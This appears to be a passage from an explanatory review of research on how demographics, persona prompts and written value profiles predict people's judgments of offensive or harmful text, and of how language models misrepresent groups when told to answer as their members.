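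Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, found a more consistent racial difference, but in a different outcome, which was how often a language model gave a text the same label as a human annotator. They used about 220,000 ratings from five datasets on offensive language and hate speech. Models matched White annotators better than Black annotators in all five datasets. No other demographic difference was consistent. For example, models matched women better than men in four datasets, but matched men better in the fifth.

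Alipour and colleagues looked for confounders, factors that could make a demographic difference appear or disappear. If Black annotators happened to receive harder texts, models' labels would match theirs less often for that reason alone. Gender, ethnicity and dataset together had a pseudo-R² of 0.015, roughly comparable to explaining 1.5% of the variance. Adding the difficulty of the text, the annotator's sensitivity to offence, the level of agreement within the annotator's group and the label itself raised this to 0.213.

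Part of that increase comes from how the researchers defined these factors. They calculated an annotator's sensitivity from the same labels that they compared with the model's output, so it was bound to help predict agreement. The racial gap became slightly larger once the analysis included the confounders, so it probably wasn't caused by differences in which texts annotators received. It is still small compared with the other influences on agreement. A company that uses a language model in place of annotators should check how well it matches Black users' judgments.

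### Do combinations of traits predict more?

Traits such as age and gender may predict little about a person's judgments alone but more in combination. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans each rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests to an AI system, from 0 to 100. The researchers recorded ten demographic and background characteristics and summarised a set of psychological tests as three further traits. These 13 traits explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings, and allowing pairs of traits to interact raised this to 6.9%. For example, political differences mattered more among people with more experience of online abuse.

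Features of the requests, such as whether they involved self-harm or crime, explained far more of the variance (27%) than the annotators' traits did. People often agree that one request is worse than another, which limits how much traits could explain. The traits that most strongly predicted higher harm ratings were experience of online abuse and frequent social media use. Annotators who were male, liberal or more educated gave lower ratings. The analysis did not select race, income, sexual orientation or the importance of religion as predictors in their own right, but race and sexual orientation made a small difference to how strongly people reacted to harm to children.

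The analysis behind the 6.9% figure could partly be fitting individual annotators rather than demographic groups. Thirteen traits form 78 possible pairs, and there were only 100 annotators, so a particular combination may describe very few of them, as in the experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues.

If one lenient man rates 150 texts, a simple analysis treats his ratings as 150 pieces of evidence that men are lenient. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) avoids this by accounting for each annotator's personal tendency to rate high or low, which Li and colleagues did not do when they tested their annotators' traits. It found no clear effect of any demographic characteristic on its own in either POPQUORN or a large hate speech dataset, although an earlier analysis of POPQUORN had found such effects. The method is designed to shrink small and uncertain effects towards zero, so this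 result doesn't prove that there are none.

Some combinations passed even this strict test. In the hate speech dataset, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger conservatives, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger liberals. These patterns partly cancel out, so looking at age alone would have hidden both. In POPQUORN, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than those of younger annotators.

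*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) introduced DEM-MoE, a model built to learn such combinations. It contains several small networks and selects two or three of them for each prediction, partly based on the annotator's demographics. One network can therefore specialise in, say, older women without having to treat all women alike. On the largest of five datasets, a set of comments rated for toxicity, DEM-MoE had lower error than the other systems tested for every demographic group. It also did well on two other datasets with a lot of disagreement, but was weaker where people agreed more or demographics mattered less.

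DEM-MoE also learns a separate representation of each annotator, and in four of the five datasets between 85% and 92% of annotators appeared in both the training and test data. At least some of its success could therefore come from learning about individuals rather than groups, although it did best on the toxicity dataset, where the overlap was only 40%. But when Wang and colleagues ran DEM-MoE on their own three datasets, it predicted individual judgments with an accuracy of 50.5%, barely better than guessing. The patterns it learns may be real in some datasets, but developers can't yet rely on them in others.

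### Is political affiliation a demographic?

Political affiliation, which datasets often list beside age and race, sometimes predicts judgments when those don't. Li and colleagues' analysis selected it as a predictor, but not race or income. Maurer and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sap and colleagues in which more conservative annotators rated anti-Black statements as less toxic than other annotators did, and posts in African American English as more toxic.

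The likely reason is that political affiliation partly reflects what someone values. Many people become liberals or conservatives because of their views on equality, tradition or free speech, and those views also affect what they find offensive. Age isn't the result of a person's opinions in this way. In Young's terms, age and race mainly indicate a person's perspective, while political affiliation also indicates something about their opinions. It is better to treat affiliation as a very short self-description, even though it appears on demographic forms. Religion has elements of both, since people may inherit a denomination but have their own view of how much it matters.

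Political affiliation is a crude self-description. It combines opinions about tax, immigration and religion that many people don't hold together, and "liberal" means different things in different countries. It also doesn't consistently predict judgments better than ordinary demographics do. It had no clear effect of its own in the two datasets that Maurer and colleagues analysed in full. In one of them, it mattered only in combination with age or with words in the text that suggest strong surprise, such as "shockingly".

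More direct questions predicted judgments better in their other analyses. They divided D3CODE's annotators into two random halves to see which effects appeared in both. The only characteristic with an effect of its own in both halves was a value, how much a person cared about protecting vulnerable people from harm. In a fourth dataset, the most consistent predictors were whether the annotator was happy to see the comment online and whether they thought the site should remove it. That result is less impressive, because those questions come close to asking for the judgment itself. A useful question has to be specific enough to reveal a value and still apply to texts the person hasn't read.

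A person's earlier judgments can also help predict their other judgments. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 one annotator's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict that person's ratings of another 50. Its average error was about 20 points out of 100, compared with about 25 when it saw everyone's average ratings instead.

### Which uses of demographics survive?

Of the three uses described earlier, recruiting and auditing are still reasonable given this evidence, but predicting an individual's judgments is not. If a new user tells the company only her age, gender and race, the company should assume that it knows almost nothing about how she will react to the joke. Demographics may still help it estimate the average reaction of a large group, if it can check the estimate against ratings from real members of that group.

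A company needs annotators from a targeted minority even when demographic group predicts judgments poorly. They may agree with everyone else about forty-nine comments in fifty and still notice that others have misread the fiftieth. But most of the variation in Wang and colleagues' figures is within groups, so a pool can match the census on age, gender and race yet miss much of the range of opinion. Recruiting several people from each group is therefore more useful than dividing the groups more finely and recruiting one person from each.

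Auditing needs even more people. A company would need nearly 400 annotators from each of groups A and B to have an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point gap between them on a single text, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The 20 annotators per comment that Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos recommend are enough only because their score combines evidence from many comments. A company can't afford 800 ratings for every joke, but it can collect them for a few disputed kinds of joke and check whether its filter's decisions repeatedly conflict with the same people's judgments.

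## What happens when a model is told to judge as a member of a group?

Sociodemographic prompting means telling a language model a person's demographic attributes and asking it to judge as that person or group would. For example, a company that wants to know what Black women think of a joke could tell a model to answer as a Black woman instead of recruiting Black women to rate it. A model can produce eight hundred ratings of the joke in minutes, while people would need days.

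Telling a model to judge as a member of a group is meant to estimate the group's view without asking its members. This is useful when a group is small or hard to reach, and it spares people from having to read abusive text as a job. But members of a group disagree with one another far more than the group as a whole differs from everyone else, so the model would have to estimate a small difference accurately.

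### The same question with and without a profile

A prompt for the religious joke might read:

> How offensive do you find this joke? Choose from (A) not offensive at all to (E) very offensive.

The version with a profile adds one line:

> You are a Black woman. How offensive do you find this joke? Choose from (A) not offensive at all to (E) very offensive.

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, put questions like these to 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The models rated how offensive Reddit comments were, how polite workplace emails were and how intimate tweets were. Each profile named one or two attributes from gender, age, race and education. The researchers compared the models' ratings with 43,402 ratings that 971 people gave to 7,210 texts, from the collection Orlikowski and colleagues assembled.

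The researchers compared the probability that a model gave to each of the five answers with the share of the group's members who had chosen it. In one example, which used Llama 70B, four men and four women had rated a comment attacking politicians who make laws about women's bodies.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's ratings | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Women's ratings | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% |
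| Model, no profile | 0% | 7% | 40% | 52% | 1% |
| Model, told it is a man | 12% | 46% | 28% | 13% | 1% |
| Model, told it is a woman | 84% | 13% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The men and women have the same average rating, halfway between B and C, so comparing averages would not show that the men's ratings clustered while the women's split.

Occhipinti and colleagues compared two rows with the similarity score that Santurkar and colleagues had used for survey answers. It rests on the earth mover's distance. To calculate this distance, take the share of answers at A, at A or B, and so on up to D, and add up the four differences between the rows. With five possible answers, the score s is 1 minus a quarter of the distance, so a perfect match scores 1. The effect of a profile is

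Δs = s with the profile − s without it

with both scores measured against the same group's ratings. For the men, the distance without a profile is 0 + 0.43 + 0.53 + 0.01 = 0.97, which gives a score of 0.76. The profile reduces the distance to 0.35 and raises the score to 0.91, so Δs is about +0.15. For the women, the score rises only from 0.64 to 0.67. A positive Δs can still leave a group badly represented. Here the model was 84% sure that a woman would find nothing offensive in the comment, when half of the women had chosen C or E.

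### Whom the models matched by default

Without a profile, the models' ratings were on average closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. The score was 0.089 higher for White annotators than for Black annotators in base models, which have learned only to predict text, and 0.047 higher in instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. A gap of 0.089 is like moving a little over a third of a model's predictions one step further from Black annotators' ratings. The scores for men and women differed by less than 0.01.

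The sizes of these gaps are not reliable. More White people than Black people rated each text, and a group with more ratings covers more of the scale, which makes it easier to match. Many texts had only one Black or Asian annotator. When the researchers kept one randomly chosen rating per group, the gaps in base models shrank substantially and a few reversed. The racial gap also shrank in the instruction-tuned models but remained in all 12. The match with college graduates depended more on the task. On offensiveness, nine of the 12 models were closest to people with no more than a high-school education.

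The racial default also appears in commercial models. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) found that ratings by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 0.14 to 0.22 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators' on a five-point scale. The gap is small, but it matches what Alipour and colleagues found on offensive language.

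### Moving away from the people named

Adding a profile improved 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it helped five, hurt five and made no difference to two, so the average effect was close to zero.

That average combines opposite effects on different groups. In instruction-tuned models, the profiles for White people and men moved the ratings closer to those groups' ratings, while the profiles for Black people, Asian people and women moved them further away. Telling a model that it was Black lowered its match with Black annotators by 0.033 across the three tasks and by 0.074 on offensiveness. The profile of a Black woman caused the largest drop, 0.087 on offensiveness. No minority profile lowered the match on politeness.

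Occhipinti and colleagues summarise this as profiles helping majority groups and hurting minorities. That doesn't quite fit the results for education, where profiles helped people with only a high-school education and hurt those with graduate degrees.

To see what the profiles were doing, the researchers compared how much each group really differed from all annotators with how much its profile moved the ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the instruction-tuned models gave these results:

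| Task | Group | Real difference | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Offensiveness | Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Offensiveness | White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Politeness | Black | +0.028 | +0.003 |
| Politeness | Asian | −0.027 | +0.029 |

Women rated comments almost exactly as everyone else did, but telling the models to judge as a woman made them predict more offense. Asian annotators found the emails less polite than average, but telling the models to judge as an Asian annotator made them rate the emails as more polite.

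The loss for Black annotators probably arose because the models were already rating comments as too offensive, so raising the ratings further moved them away from almost everyone's. Exaggeration alone can't explain it, because a model that started at the overall human average and rose by 0.080 would end up closer to a group at +0.052. On politeness, the models started far too low, at 0.38 when the human average was 0.58. The same upward shift improved their scores there, even though only five of the 11 politeness profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group actually differed.

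A change in a model's answers is no evidence that it has any information about the group. Schäfer and colleagues tested this with placebo profiles, which gave the model a zodiac sign, a house number and a favourite colour. These also changed the ratings, sometimes by more than the demographic profiles did, but the changes followed no consistent pattern.

Surveys give similar results. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, compared answers from two open-weight models with more than 70,000 answers that Americans had given to the World Values Survey. Giving the models detailed profiles of the respondents did not clearly improve the match overall and often made it worse. Results for most questions hardly changed, and most of the distortion was in a few questions and among underrepresented groups.

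### Does instruction tuning cause it?

Eleven of the models in Occhipinti and colleagues' study came in both a base and an instruction-tuned version, which share the same original training. In the base versions, the profile improved the match for every group. It worsened the match for particular groups only after instruction tuning.

This is good evidence that something in the later training matters. The effect was stronger when the researchers reworded the prompt as an interview in which the annotator describes themselves. Larger models were no better at using a profile. But instruction tuning covers several kinds of training, often including RLHF, and the study can't show which one is responsible. The base models also began with worse scores, so they had more room to improve.

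Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, blame the original training data instead. They built a profile of each model from the cases in which it chose a label that no human annotator had chosen. With profiles built from three datasets, four small models least resembled men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, although this was the largest group of annotators in the comparison. The researchers suspect that the models all learned from web text with few African perspectives. But all four models were instruction-tuned, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Both could be true, since web text could produce the default match with White annotators while later training changes how a model responds to an assigned profile.

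### What a model writes when given an identity

Ratings don't show why a model thinks a group would object. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked for free-text answers instead. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities. Some answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to, such as a White person answering as a Black person. Four models then answered the same questions under each identity, 100 times each.

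When researchers asked GPT-4 to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it replied that it might see the issue differently because it couldn't fully see pictures of crowds at the border. A sighted person might guess that this is what matters to blind people about immigration. By most of the researchers' measures, the models' answers for non-binary people and people with impaired vision were closer to outsiders' imitations of these groups than to what members wrote about themselves. The same was true for White people when the question was what their life is like, but not when it was about politics.

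Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson's explanation is that online text seldom states its author's identity, and the words "blind person" are often written by someone who isn't blind. The models therefore learn mostly what people write about a group. In support of this, replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the models' answers closer to those of Black participants.

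These models date from the summer of 2023. The researchers also found no such problem when they asked whether a message was toxic, because the identity made very little difference to what anyone wrote. Their result matters more to a company that wants to understand an objection than to one that only wants to label messages as toxic or not.

### Flattening and caricature

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson also found flattening, in which the differences within a group disappear. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to cover only three of the five positions on the researchers' scale. When answering as non-binary people, the models often described the hardship of others ignoring their pronouns. By contrast, one human participant wrote about misconceptions over who "qualifies" as non-binary, and another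 used both "he" and "they".

The researchers attribute flattening to training that rewards the likeliest text, but this can't be the whole explanation, because a model that predicted its training text perfectly would reproduce the variety in it. Later training probably contributes, since RLHF can make a model give the answer of a 60% majority almost every time. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that alignment training narrowed the spread of simulated survey answers unevenly across countries. The models kept 70% to 87% of the real spread for Western, rich and democratic countries, but only 11% for Nigeria.

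Another failure is caricature, which *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) defines as a simulation that makes a group recognisable by exaggerating its supposed characteristics, at the expense of a real response to the topic. Asked to write a forum comment about computers and electronics as "a person", GPT-4 wrote about computers, but when asked to write as a non-binary person, it wrote about identity. Caricature was worse on broad topics, such as health, than on specific ones. A simulation can still contain stereotypes if it scores low for caricature. GPT-4's simulations of women scored low, but one portrayed a woman delighted with her new vacuum cleaner.

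Flattening and caricature can occur together, and both make group membership look more important than it is. In the earlier example, 60% of group A and 50% of group B objected to a text, and group membership explained 1% of the variation. If a model predicts that 90% of A and 10% of B will object, it exaggerates the difference between the groups and removes most of the disagreement within each, so group membership explains 64% of the variation in its predictions.

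Models can greatly overstate how much people's political views explain their other attitudes. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that political views explain about 10% of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in models' simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5% among people and up to 67% in a model's answers.

Making a model's answers more random doesn't restore the missing people. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, until it wrote nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than human answers did. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested higher temperatures, invented life stories and instructions to be diverse. Real people who disagree with their group usually still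 disagree with it a week later, but these methods made simulated people less predictable from their politics only by making them inconsistent. On one family of models, the simulated people's reliability when asked the same questions ten days apart was 33% to 59% of the human level.

### Several views from each group

A more promising approach is to stop asking for the one view that a group is supposed to hold. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, estimate how a country's population would answer a survey question without training on any survey answers. Their method has three stages:

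1. A model decides whether education, religion or ethnicity is relevant to the question, in addition to age and gender. The system combines these attributes into groups, such as Christian men of working age with a degree, and drops implausible combinations.
2. For each group, a model invents a typical person and then writes one to three different opinions that someone like this might hold.
3. A model predicts a spread of answers from each opinion. The system averages these within each group and then across the groups.

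For a Belgian question about Germany's influence in the European Union, the system wrote three opinions for non-religious men with degrees. One was that Germany had too much influence, another that it had about the right amount, and the third that it had too little. For a typical question, the system produced 16 groups and 44 opinions.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 28,763 question-country combinations, covering 2,088 questions and 131 countries, and on a smaller set about health and the environment. They measured error by the Jensen–Shannon distance between the predicted and real answers, where 0 is a perfect match. Across four models and both sets, the error was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than with Modular Pluralism, the earlier system that merges answers from models of different communities.

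They then removed parts of the method one at a time, a procedure called ablation. These are the errors on the large set, with every group counting equally:

| Version | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country name only | 0.322 | 0.418 | 0.391 | 0.408 |
| Groups, one opinion each | 0.306 | 0.340 | 0.385 | 0.396 |
| Several opinions, no groups | 0.302 | 0.311 | 0.306 | 0.315 |
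| Same attributes for every question | 0.289 | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.289 |
| Full method | 0.287 | 0.267 | 0.268 | 0.276 |

Limiting each group to one opinion hurt the results most. With the two Qwen models, dividing a country into dozens of demographic groups and giving each a single view was barely better than naming only the country. Asking for several opinions without mentioning any group achieved about 70% of the full method's improvement, averaged over the four models, so most of the gain came from allowing disagreement. Including groups improved the results further.

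On the health and environment questions, by contrast, using the same attributes for every question hurt performance the most, so choosing relevant ones mattered more. Mistral-7B was an exception to the general pattern, because it did best on these questions with one opinion per group.

Some of the gain may come from averaging, since averaging dozens of predictions makes a model that is too sure of one answer look better, even if the opinions behind the predictions are arbitrary. To check, Wu and colleagues compared the predictions with survey answers from real people in the same groups, where these were available (79% of groups). Allowing several opinions cut the error for these groups from 0.381 to 0.267, so the improvement does not come only from mistakes cancelling out across a country. The error for groups was still higher than the 0.211 for whole countries.

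The method worked slightly better when every group counted equally than when larger groups counted for more. If the simulated groups were accurate, weighting them by population should have given the best estimate of the population. Wu and colleagues found that errors tended to be greater for the larger groups, which helps explain the result. It also suggests that the simulated groups serve partly to produce varied opinions and do not yet reliably represent the real groups.

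### Estimating a spread is not speaking for someone

Suppose the company uses this method for the joke. The system writes opinions for five invented religious women over 65, and three of them object. Treated as an estimate, this means about 60% of such women would object. The company can test that figure by surveying some of them, and the figure can be right even if none of the invented women resembles a real person.

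When a religious woman of 70 joins the platform, the company can't determine from the estimate which of the five opinions she holds, if any. If it sets her filter to match the most common one, it is speaking for her rather than estimating the views of a population.

People who build these simulations often say they are not meant to predict what individuals think or do. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) states that it aims to approximate the responses of groups, not replicate individual behaviour. Wu and colleagues say that their system is not designed to predict any identifiable person's beliefs, and that its output should not replace surveys or consultation with affected communities.

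Even a good estimate of the spread has limited uses. In Coyne's terms, it may be evidence about a community, but it has no authority because nobody in the community took part. The largest errors also often concern groups that are hard to recruit, which is where the company most needs the estimate. The company could reasonably use it to find jokes that are likely to divide opinion, then pay real people to rate them. To learn what the new user thinks, the company needs information from her, such as her earlier judgments or her own account of what she values.

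## Can a written description of a person's values predict their judgments?

Suppose the new user has rated twenty jokes, and the company sums up her ratings in a sentence such as "She tolerates mockery of religious institutions but objects to jokes that humiliate ordinary believers." This summary is a value profile, a short natural-language description of a person's values that a model uses to predict their judgments. The model can apply it to jokes she has never seen, and she could read it herself, unlike most of the data companies store about their users.

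A plausible description of a person's values may not predict their judgments. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had language models write profiles from people's ratings, then measured how well the profiles predicted other ratings by the same people.

### From ratings to a profile and back

The method uses two language models, an encoder that writes the profile and a decoder that makes predictions from it:

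1. The researchers randomly split each person's ratings into two sets, with at least two ratings in each.
2. The encoder reads the first set and writes a bulleted list of values or beliefs the person may have. Its instructions allow speculation and ask for general beliefs that could apply to other situations.
3. The decoder receives this profile and an item from the second set, and gives a probability to each possible answer.
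4. The researchers compare those probabilities with the answer the person actually gave.

They trained the decoder on half of the people and tested it on the other half, so it couldn't succeed by recognising individuals the way the models in Orlikowski and colleagues' experiment had.

They did not train the encoder, partly to keep the profiles readable. Rewarding it for good predictions might have led it to use wording that helped the decoder but meant little to a person. They used two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and the more capable Gemini 1.5 Pro as encoders, and a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters as the decoder.

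### Measuring usable information

The decoder's loss on one rating is −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the person's actual answer. The loss is 0.22 if p is 80% and 1.61 if p is 20%. The decoder's score is its average loss over all the test ratings, so lower scores mean better predictions.

Sorensen and colleagues trained separate decoders with different information about each person: nothing, demographics, some of the person's past ratings, or a profile. They then calculated

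usable information = average loss with nothing − average loss with the information

Suppose the average loss is 0.60 when the decoder has no information about the person, 0.50 when it has her past ratings and 0.525 when it has a profile written from those ratings. The ratings contain 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 of usable information and the profile contains 0.60 − 0.525 = 0.075, so the profile preserves 75% of that information. A decoder that always gave the right answer a 55% probability would have a loss of 0.60. The corresponding probabilities are 61% with the ratings and 59% with the profile.

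How much information is "usable" depends on the decoder. A better model might extract more information from the same ratings, so the same profile could preserve a smaller share of it.

### What the profiles preserved

The researchers used six datasets. The table gives the usable information in each kind of description, with profiles by Gemini 1.5 Pro and the largest number of past ratings they tried (8 to 32):

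| Dataset | What people judged | Annotators | Demographics | Profile | Past ratings | Share preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | Political and social questions, US | 10,000 | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Hatespeech-Kumar | Toxicity of online comments | 864 | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| DICES | Toxicity of chatbot conversations | 160 | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| ValuePrism | Morality of actions | 4,500 | – | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |
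| Habermas | Political opinions, UK | 259 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 52% |
| PRISM | Which chatbot reply is better | 1,400 | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 220% |

Past ratings predicted best on all four large datasets. Profiles came second and preserved over 70% of the usable information. Demographics were nearly useless except on OpinionQA. Across the three large datasets of real people, giving the decoder a profile worked about as well as giving it four to eight of the person's ratings.

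The 94% for ValuePrism is not comparable with the others because each of its "annotators" is a single value, right or duty, not a person. It is much easier to derive a description from judgments that reflect one value than from those of a person who holds many.

The two small datasets, with 3,100 and 8,000 ratings, are too noisy to support firm conclusions. A profile can't contain more evidence about a person than the ratings it came from, so the 220% for PRISM looks impossible. A strong encoder could explain part of it by putting the evidence into a form that a weaker decoder can use more easily, but chance is a simpler explanation because both gains on PRISM were tiny and uncertain.

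Even on the large datasets, where profiles preserve most of the usable information in past ratings, most judgments remain hard to predict. On the three datasets with real people, past ratings reduced the loss by only 14% to 16%, and profiles reduced it by 10% to 12%. On the online comments, a profile raised accuracy from 70.5% to 74.8%. With profiles, the company would make fewer mistakes about its users' reactions, but it would still make many.

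The results also depended heavily on which model wrote the profiles. On DICES, predictions based on either Gemma model's profiles were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. On the online comments, the smaller Gemma's profiles preserved 18% of the usable information, the larger Gemma's 33% and Gemini's 76%. All three models are now old, and a current model might write better profiles.

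### Why demographics won on OpinionQA

The demographic information for OpinionQA included political ideology and party, which are close to what the survey asked about. Ideology alone provided 0.091 of usable information and party 0.069, while race provided 0.004 and sex, education and income 0.002 each. When Sorensen and colleagues gave the decoder only the characteristics they classed as identity, those provided 0.015 in total, about an eighth of what a profile provided.

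If political affiliation is really a very short self-description, OpinionQA is hardly an exception. On a political survey, affiliation is about as informative as a profile that a model infers from a person's answers. Using both worked better than using either alone, and as well as using 32 past ratings.

The online comments show a smaller effect of the same kind. Knowing only how important religion was to a person provided 0.010, more than all 18 recorded characteristics together, which suggests that the decoder was worse at using the longer list. The company with the moderation filter may learn more from one well-chosen question than from a page of demographics.

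### Grouping people by what they value

Profiles can also be used to group people without deciding in advance that age or race should define the groups. Sorensen and colleagues drew 100 profiles at random and had the decoder predict ratings under each one. They then searched for a small set of profiles that gave the lowest total loss when they assigned each person to the profile in the set that best fit that person's ratings. This method can group two people who rated none of the same items, whereas ordinary methods of grouping people by their ratings usually require some items in common.

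On DICES, two groups preserved 60% of the usable information. One group's profile described high tolerance for offensive language and a narrow definition of toxicity, while the other's described strong reactions to hostility and sensitivity to possible harm. Four groups preserved 88%, and they cut across every demographic category almost evenly. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that no single demographic category explained more than 1.7% of the disagreement in that dataset.

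On OpinionQA, two groups preserved just over half of the usable information, but they largely matched political ideology. One group was mostly self-described liberals and the other almost entirely self-described conservatives, although the encoder had no access to these labels. The method can therefore recover a familiar division when it matters and find a different one otherwise. Sorensen and colleagues report that the OpinionQA groups had descriptions such as "Economically Conservative, but Populist on Trade", but readers can't check the full versions because the appendix repeats the DICES descriptions under OpinionQA, presumably by mistake.

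Other disagreements didn't reduce to a few types. On the online comments, sorting people into two groups was no better than not grouping them at all, and eight groups preserved only 46%. A platform that let users choose between a "strict" and a "relaxed" filter might satisfy people like the DICES annotators but do little for people who object to different things.

On DICES, eight groups preserved 93% of the usable information, while giving each person their own profile preserved only 71%. This is probably because the grouping method tests many profiles against a person's ratings and keeps the best, while the encoder writes one profile without testing it. A company could apply the same method to individuals by having a model write ten profiles of a user and keeping the one that best fits the user's ratings.

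The DICES groups also give reason to doubt that these are really profiles of values. Annotators may be strict or lenient because of a belief about harm, or just out of a habit of using one end of a scale. Some of the descriptions are plainly about habits, such as "Inconsistency in application of criteria". In a later study, *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), the prompt for writing a "value profile" explicitly includes the annotator's scoring bias, strictness, writing style and "quirks". These details help a model imitate an annotator without explaining what the annotator cares about.

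### Does the decoder follow the words?

A decoder could make good predictions from a profile for reasons unrelated to the profile's meaning. To check for this, Sorensen and colleagues found, for each item, the two profiles out of 100 that produced the most different predictions. They then gave a judge both profiles and both sets of probabilities, and asked which profile went with which set.

One item was about choosing not to get a vaccine. One profile put the collective good above individual needs, and the other described a strong belief in individual liberty. One set of probabilities gave a 92% chance of the answer "moral", and the other gave a 94% chance of "immoral". The decoder matched the liberty profile with the set favoring "moral", as most readers would.

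The judge matched them correctly 80% of the time on PRISM and 90% to 96% on the other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. But the judge was Gemini, from the same family as the model that wrote the profiles, and the researchers had chosen the pairs with the largest differences. The test is good evidence that the decoder responds sensibly to strong contrasts. Profiles that differ only slightly, like those of two believers with different views on satire, would be a harder test.

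The decoder's probabilities were also well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. Calibration matters because people with the same values can still answer differently, so a decoder that always gave one answer a 100% chance would misrepresent them.

Profiles were much less successful at predicting which items people would disagree about. For three datasets, the researchers simulated 100 annotators per item from profiles and estimated how often two of them would agree. These estimates were positively correlated with real agreement but explained less than 20% of its variation (R² below 0.2). Some of this weakness may come from the measure of real agreement, which was unreliable because most items had only about five real ratings. Either way, the company couldn't yet rely on simulated annotators to identify controversial jokes.

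The method also didn't help much with predicting what people write. Sorensen and colleagues trained a decoder to produce the reasons that British participants gave for their opinions. Neither profiles nor demographics significantly improved its predictions, but past examples did. Those examples also show how someone writes, and the dataset was small.

### Value statements against demographics

In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) compared values and demographics using a person's own survey answers instead of a summary. They converted 253 questions from the World Values Survey into plain statements, such as "I don't believe in life after death". The resulting dataset, IndieValueCatalog, covers about 93,000 people, with an average of 242 statements each.

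For each of 800 people, a model read between 50 and 200 of the person's statements and then predicted their answers to 39 other questions. Some versions of the test gave the model demographic facts, such as age, religion and occupation, instead of the statements or in addition to them. These are the results when the model only had to choose the right side of a question, such as "agree" or "disagree":

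| Prediction method | Information about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nothing | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | Demographics | 60.3% |
| GPT-4o | 50 value statements | 60.6% |
| GPT-4o | 200 value statements | 63.5% |
| Most common answer in the survey | Nothing | 65.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the survey | Demographics | 67.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the survey | 200 value statements | 73.5% |

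Without training, models predicted judgments little better from value statements than from demographics. GPT-4o did about as well with demographics as with 50 statements, and even with 200 statements it did worse than a rule that predicted the most common answer for everyone. None of the ten untrained models beat that rule. When the task required finer distinctions, such as between agreeing and agreeing strongly, GPT-4o was more accurate with demographics (40.7%) than with 200 statements (35.6%).

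After training, the small Llama model was more accurate than simply predicting the most common answer, by about 2.5 points when given demographics and 8.5 when given value statements. The value statements evidently contained much more information about each person than the demographics did, but the untrained models couldn't make good use of it.

This also helps explain why two untrained models responded differently when demographics were added to value statements. GPT-4o's predictions improved only slightly, which could have been due to chance, while those of GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, improved significantly. Jiang and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini struggled to interpret the statements and found a label such as a country or religion easier to use. When demographics improve predictions, the improvement may therefore reflect the model's limits more than it reflects anything about the people.

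The researchers also tried a method with no language model. For each person, they found the 24 others in the survey who shared the most answers with that person and used their majority answer as the prediction. This was right 73.7% of the time, slightly better than the trained model in the table, though it required searching the answers of about 92,000 people. The best version of the Llama model reached 74.7% after training on 1,600 people's answers to each question. For prediction alone, a description of someone's values is worth having only if it is more accurate than this comparison with similar people.

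Evidence from sources other than surveys is less favourable to self-description. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* used what Reddit users had revealed about themselves in posts to predict how they would judge other people's conduct. Demographic details predicted their verdicts better than any other kind of disclosure. Five of the user's past comments on similar situations predicted them better still, and also did better than many or all of the user's posts. This is weak evidence against profiles, because people on Reddit mention whatever suits the conversation, which is different from describing their values. It does suggest that a few relevant judgments predict judgments better than a long and unfocused record.

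### Summaries, numbers and groups

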